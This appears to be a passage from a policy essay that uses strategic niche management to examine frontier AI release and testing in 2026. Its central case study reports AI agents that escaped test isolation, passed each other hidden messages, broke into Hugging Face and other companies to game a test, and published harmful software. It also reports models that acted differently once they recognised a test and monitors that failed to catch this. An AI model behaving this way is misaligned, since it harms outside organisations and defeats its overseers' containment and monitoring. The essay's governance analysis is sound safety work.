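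Outsiders have trouble checking such judgements. Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, argue that most of the expertise belongs to companies with their own interests, and that the cost of the technology prevents universities from scrutinising it independently. Anthropic admits that its assessments rely increasingly on subjective judgement, because Mythos Preview gets top marks on many of the company's objective tests. In *Behold Mythos!*, the education company DeepLearning.AI mentions the suspicion that talk of danger can also be good advertising, though it considers the split between a public and a restricted model reasonable.

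Defenders of company-run trials reply that developers are no longer the only ones judging their work. Developers publish safety frameworks that commit them to certain tests and precautions, and give outside testers early access. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards, and METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, tested its successor. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties in January 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

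These checks make it harder for a company to hide a bad result or ignore its own promises. They do less to constrain the release decision, because the company still writes the framework and outside testers usually can't stop a release. By August, Anthropic had raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from its models' own behaviour from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests, and it still released new models in September. Anthropic was candid about the change, and the release may have been right, but the company made both the risk estimate and the release decision itself.

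The June suspension showed that a government could overrule a developer, but there was no agreed procedure for doing so. The order gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* criticises the lack of a set government approval process. An EU sandbox has an advantage here because the firm and the authority agree a plan beforehand and the law specifies when the authority may stop the test.

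### Whether frontier AI needs shielding

Strategic niche management was meant for technologies that could not yet compete. Frontier AI has vast private capital and more than a billion users, so it hardly needs government help to find a market. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, treats AI as an emerging regime. Investment funds data centres and chips, which make more capable systems possible. Those systems may raise productivity, and the expectation that they will do so attracts more investment.

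In Herrera's account, a technology becomes infrastructure when people organise their work around it, need access to it to take part, and can't easily replace it. Fable 5 met this description only in part. Three days after its launch, Anthropic described it as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people", but customers could still use the company's other models while it was switched off. Herrera's framework is conceptual, and he does not test it against data. Still, "infrastructure" fits AI as a whole better than "niche" does. Investors may cover an AI company's losses, much as the makers of the Smart car covered theirs, but a niche is also a limited field of use, and frontier AI is spreading through most of the economy.

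Some uses of AI can still struggle. A speech-recognition tool for a minority language may never find enough paying customers, even if the model it runs on is well funded. Small firms and universities can't afford to train frontier models. Herrera uses Spain and Chile as examples of countries outside the frontier, which may adopt AI widely without controlling the finance or infrastructure behind it. Volunteers who maintain open-source software need time and money to benefit from a tool that finds their mistakes. SNM could help in these cases by protecting the use or the users instead of the frontier developer.

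Sometimes the barrier to experimentation is a safeguard. At launch, Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model, including harmless ones from medical researchers. Anthropic planned a programme that would remove this restriction for a small number of these researchers. This would be much like an SNM niche, in which a limited group works under different rules. But the restriction was meant to make biological weapons harder to develop, so lifting it needs a stronger justification than offering cheap parking to a car-sharing club.

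### Protecting the technology or protecting society

SNM shields a technology from society's pressures, whereas a staged release restricts a model to protect society. If a sponsor withdraws a subsidy too early, a promising electric car may disappear and its backers lose money. Lifting a model's restrictions too early may instead harm people who never agreed to take part in the experiment.

The burden of proof should therefore differ between protected niches and staged release. SNM researchers worry about protection that lasts too long, so the sponsor of an electric car has to justify continuing it. The developer of a dangerous model should have to justify lifting restrictions on it, even though the developer loses sales and rivals have time to catch up with each month of delay.

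Restricting access also leaves some people less protected than others. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cybersecurity tools, but by early June it had selected only about 200 organisations for Project Glasswing. Others benefited when those partners fixed software that both used. But a town's water company outside the project still had to find and fix the flaws in its own ageing software without the model.

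## AI agents that left their test environments, and the problem of catastrophic tail risk

A staged release begins inside the company, often in a test environment. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that such environments had failed to contain their AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by operating software themselves. The agents had got into other organisations' systems during tests.

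### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI tested how well several models could break into software. It ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have, and it intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents found previously unknown security flaws, reached the internet and left one another messages in shared software. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for help with the test. Most already had the correct answer, but they had read online that the test would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in could not have improved those agents' scores.

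From 10 July the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's internal messaging. They also got into accounts on four other services, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says rogue AI agent attack hit other companies* (2026). OpenAI said its own customers' data was unaffected.

Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company linked its models to the breach the next day and disclosed this on 21 July. It locked away the main model's weights and paused part of the training of its latest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. Staff who receive a severe alert must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30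 minutes that the alarm is false.

Outside researchers later found that OpenAI's agents had also been leaving messages on a German coding wiki since mid-May, in more than 15,000 edits. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that OpenAI had known for weeks and said it had not disclosed the incident because it was similar to others it had shared. By 26 September the company had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). The number of notifications is a poor measure of severity, and OpenAI told ITPro that the Hugging Face breach remained the most serious case.

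### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and it reported the findings in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Claude models had been trying to retrieve hidden information from fictional companies. The models were told there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises, had left a connection open.

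In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the company was real.

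Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day the review began. It notified the affected organisations four days later. Neither of the two it managed to reach had noticed anything. A similar misconfiguration at Irregular let an OpenAI model into an outside website, according to OpenAI.

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious. Anthropic also withdrew part of its July explanation, which had treated the incidents mainly as operational failures in which the models mistook real systems for simulated ones. It now concluded that the models had discounted good evidence that the systems were real, and had acted recklessly. Most of what outsiders know about these incidents still comes from Anthropic, though METR is investigating independently.

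None of these incidents was a catastrophe. Neither company reported any injuries or lasting disruption to essential services.

### Whether the AI Act covers such tests

The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people at the time, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews reporting cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission said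 only that it was still assessing the replies.

Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which ETO AGORA reproduces, exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service, but not "testing in real world conditions". An escape fits neither category well. The Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data, and nobody planned to try these models on Hugging Face.

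Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, told MLex (2026) that the exemption cannot create a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. The Commission said that internal use of a model might itself count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each case separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not give enough legal certainty. He said the Act would need updating if the exemption did cover escapes.

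Uuk's reading fits the apparent purpose of the exemption, which makes most sense when a test affects nobody outside it. But a law that applies only after an agent has escaped can punish a developer for poor containment without having required good containment beforehand. Under the Commission's reading, the Act would cover the test itself, but it would also cover much ordinary research.

### Four conditions that SNM takes for granted

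SNM relies on failures being small, visible, reversible and confined to the experiment, although its founders did not state these conditions. A flat battery in an electric van meets all four. The driver notices at once, a mechanic can recharge it, and the main consequence is a late delivery.

The harm in 2026 was mostly small, but the design of the tests did little to limit it. OpenAI's agents were looking for answers to a test, and an agent with a worse goal could have used the same access. When Anthropic re-ran its research model from various points in the incident, the model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped in the original incident only by luck.

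Visibility was worse. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident. In late May, OpenAI staff saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who led the response to a security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was. They fixed the flaws they had found, and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents had rebuilt their message board and regained internet access. In SNM's terms, the July repair was first-order learning, because OpenAI improved the test environment without questioning the assumption that the agents were working alone.

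Some of the harm was reversible, since companies can rebuild servers and change passwords, but they can't be sure of recovering every copy of stolen data. The last condition was not met at all, because the damage fell on organisations that had no part in the experiment and, in several cases, did not know it was happening.

### What a run of clean trials can prove

A developer who tests a model *n* times without a failure can put a 95 per cent upper bound of about 3/*n* on its failure rate when *n* is large. This assumes that the trials are independent and that each has the same probability *p* of failure, so the probability that all *n* pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5 per cent, since any higher failure rate would make *n* passes even less likely. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is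 about −3.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3 per cent | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 0.003 per cent | 30,000 |
| 3 million | One in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | One in a billion | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the trials alone can't establish that. A thousand failures in a billion uses would be an excellent record if each failure meant a late delivery. If a single failure could kill millions of people, the developer would need a bound well below one in a billion. Establishing that bound would take more trials without a failure than there will ever be uses, and the system might cause the catastrophe during one of those trials.

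A modest sample can easily miss a rare failure. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A random check of 1,000 of those runs would have had about a 96 per cent chance of missing all six.

Even the 3/*n* bound is too low if the trials are not independent. Four of Anthropic's six runs were attempts at the same exercise with the same misconfiguration. OpenAI's agents shared what they discovered, so one agent's success made the next one's more likely. A thousand agents that can communicate may provide much less evidence than a thousand independent trials.

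The bound also applies only to uses that resemble the trials. The public will give a model tasks that the developer never thought of, and some people will try to make it fail. Suppose one use in 10,000 is of a kind the trials did not include, and the model fails on every such use. A billion uses would then produce 100,000 failures, however many trials the model had passed.

A model may also behave differently because it is in a test. If so, more clean trials would show only how it behaves in tests. Anthropic ran into this problem when it recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. But the newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic could not tell how they would act on real systems. A model can also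 behave worse in a test than in ordinary use. OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its public product could cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

### Trial and error, and its limits

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended trial and error in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that nobody can foresee every danger, and that a rule against trying anything before it has been proved safe would block inventions that make people safer. He thought societies do better to take many small risks, learn from the errors and build up the means to recover. Someone who agrees with Wildavsky could see the 2026 incidents as examples of trial and error, in which a few organisations suffered limited breaches and the developers improved their monitoring before their agents could do anything worse. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face breach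 a "warning shot".

This defence makes an exception for irreversible harm, because people can learn from a disaster only if they can still change course afterwards. It is hard to decide when the exception applies. People can imagine a catastrophe from almost any new technology, so if imagining one were enough, the exception would cover nearly all of them. With AI agents there is also evidence, since some have already evaded isolation, worked together without permission and gone unnoticed for weeks. These incidents support strict precautions, but they don't show how likely a catastrophe is.

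Ibo van de Poel, a Dutch philosopher of technology, offers a more detailed test in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016). He treats the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society and lists 16 conditions for running it responsibly. Organisers should contain the risks as far as reasonably possible, scale up gradually, monitor what happens, and be able and willing to stop. They should also ask whether they could learn the same things another way.

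These conditions make explicit much of what SNM leaves implicit, but they are less adequate for catastrophic tail risk. Even the best containment reasonably possible may not be good enough. Gradual scaling helps if small trials give warning of large failures, as when a few leaking batteries reveal a fault before a city buys a thousand buses. It helps less if a dangerous ability appears only in a more capable model or only when many agents work together.

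Refusing to run trials also has risks. OpenAI and Anthropic ran these tests to find out what safeguards their models needed, and without the tests they would have released models they understood less well. The incidents also exposed behaviour that Anthropic's other pre-release checks had missed. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon. If so, defenders need to know what those models will be able to do.

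This is a good argument against banning such tests, but it doesn't justify every way of running them. OpenAI could have learned most of the same things with monitoring it already used elsewhere in the company. Developers can often replace a risky trial with a safer one by waiting a few months. The argument is weak when a failed trial could itself be the catastrophe, because there might be nobody left to learn from it.

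### Making containment a condition of entry

One way to adapt SNM would be to require organisers to show an independent assessor, before a trial begins, that they can contain and stop it. The assessor would look for ways out of the test environment. Someone would also have to stop a running system without warning and measure how long it took. Authorities can already suspend a trial in an EU sandbox, but this rule would require proof beforehand that the suspension would work in time.

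Such a check would probably have prevented all four incidents at Anthropic, because it should have revealed the open internet connections. It might not have prevented the incident at OpenAI, which had tested and validated its environment, because the agents got out through flaws that nobody at the company knew about. A stop linked to good monitoring could still have limited the damage. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but this estimate may be too favourable because the company made it after improving its monitoring with the incident in mind.

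Containment also prevents developers from learning much of what they could learn from real use. It therefore suits tests of dangerous abilities better than trials of everyday use, where a reliable way to stop the system matters more. A developer can no longer contain a model or reliably stop it once the model's weights are published. A test environment that has contained a hundred weaker models may not contain a stronger one, just as trials without incidents provide little evidence about unfamiliar conditions.

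### Protecting safety technologies

SNM could also shelter technologies that make AI safer, instead of AI in general. This follows the idea of differential technology development, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002. *Differential Technology Development* (Sandbrink and colleagues, 2022) develops the idea and argues that governments and funders should bring forward technologies that reduce risk and, where necessary, delay those that increase it. For AI, the technologies to bring forward might include monitoring tools, secure test environments and methods for inspecting a model's internal workings.

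A public fund could, for example, pay several developers to try an independent monitoring tool alongside their own. If it worked, governments could require developers to use such tools, which would create a market for them. This is close to SNM's original purpose, because better monitoring at OpenAI would have benefited Hugging Face, which was not paying for it. SNM's two aims, learning whether a technology is desirable and speeding up its use, also conflict less when the technology is meant to prevent harm. If the monitor failed, it would do little damage because the existing safeguards would still be in place, so the trial comes much closer to meeting the four conditions.

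Safety tools can still create risks. When Anthropic tested new monitors on records of its incidents, the monitors that read a model's written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A developer that trusted such a monitor might drop other precautions. Some safety work also speeds up AI in general. For example, training models to follow instructions made them less likely to give harmful answers, but it also made chatbots much easier to sell. Sponsors would have to judge each tool by how developers were likely to use it.

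Protected niches also develop slowly. Hoogma and colleagues found that they took five years or more to influence the wider system, whereas OpenAI's research model went from the start of training to the Hugging Face breach in about two months. Subsidies for safety tools are unlikely to close that gap unless developers also slow the riskier work. OpenAI did so temporarily when it paused training, and Anthropic says it supports a co-ordinated and verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI. A pause would protect safety technologies much as a subsidy protected the electric car, by giving them time to improve before they had to cope with a stronger rival.
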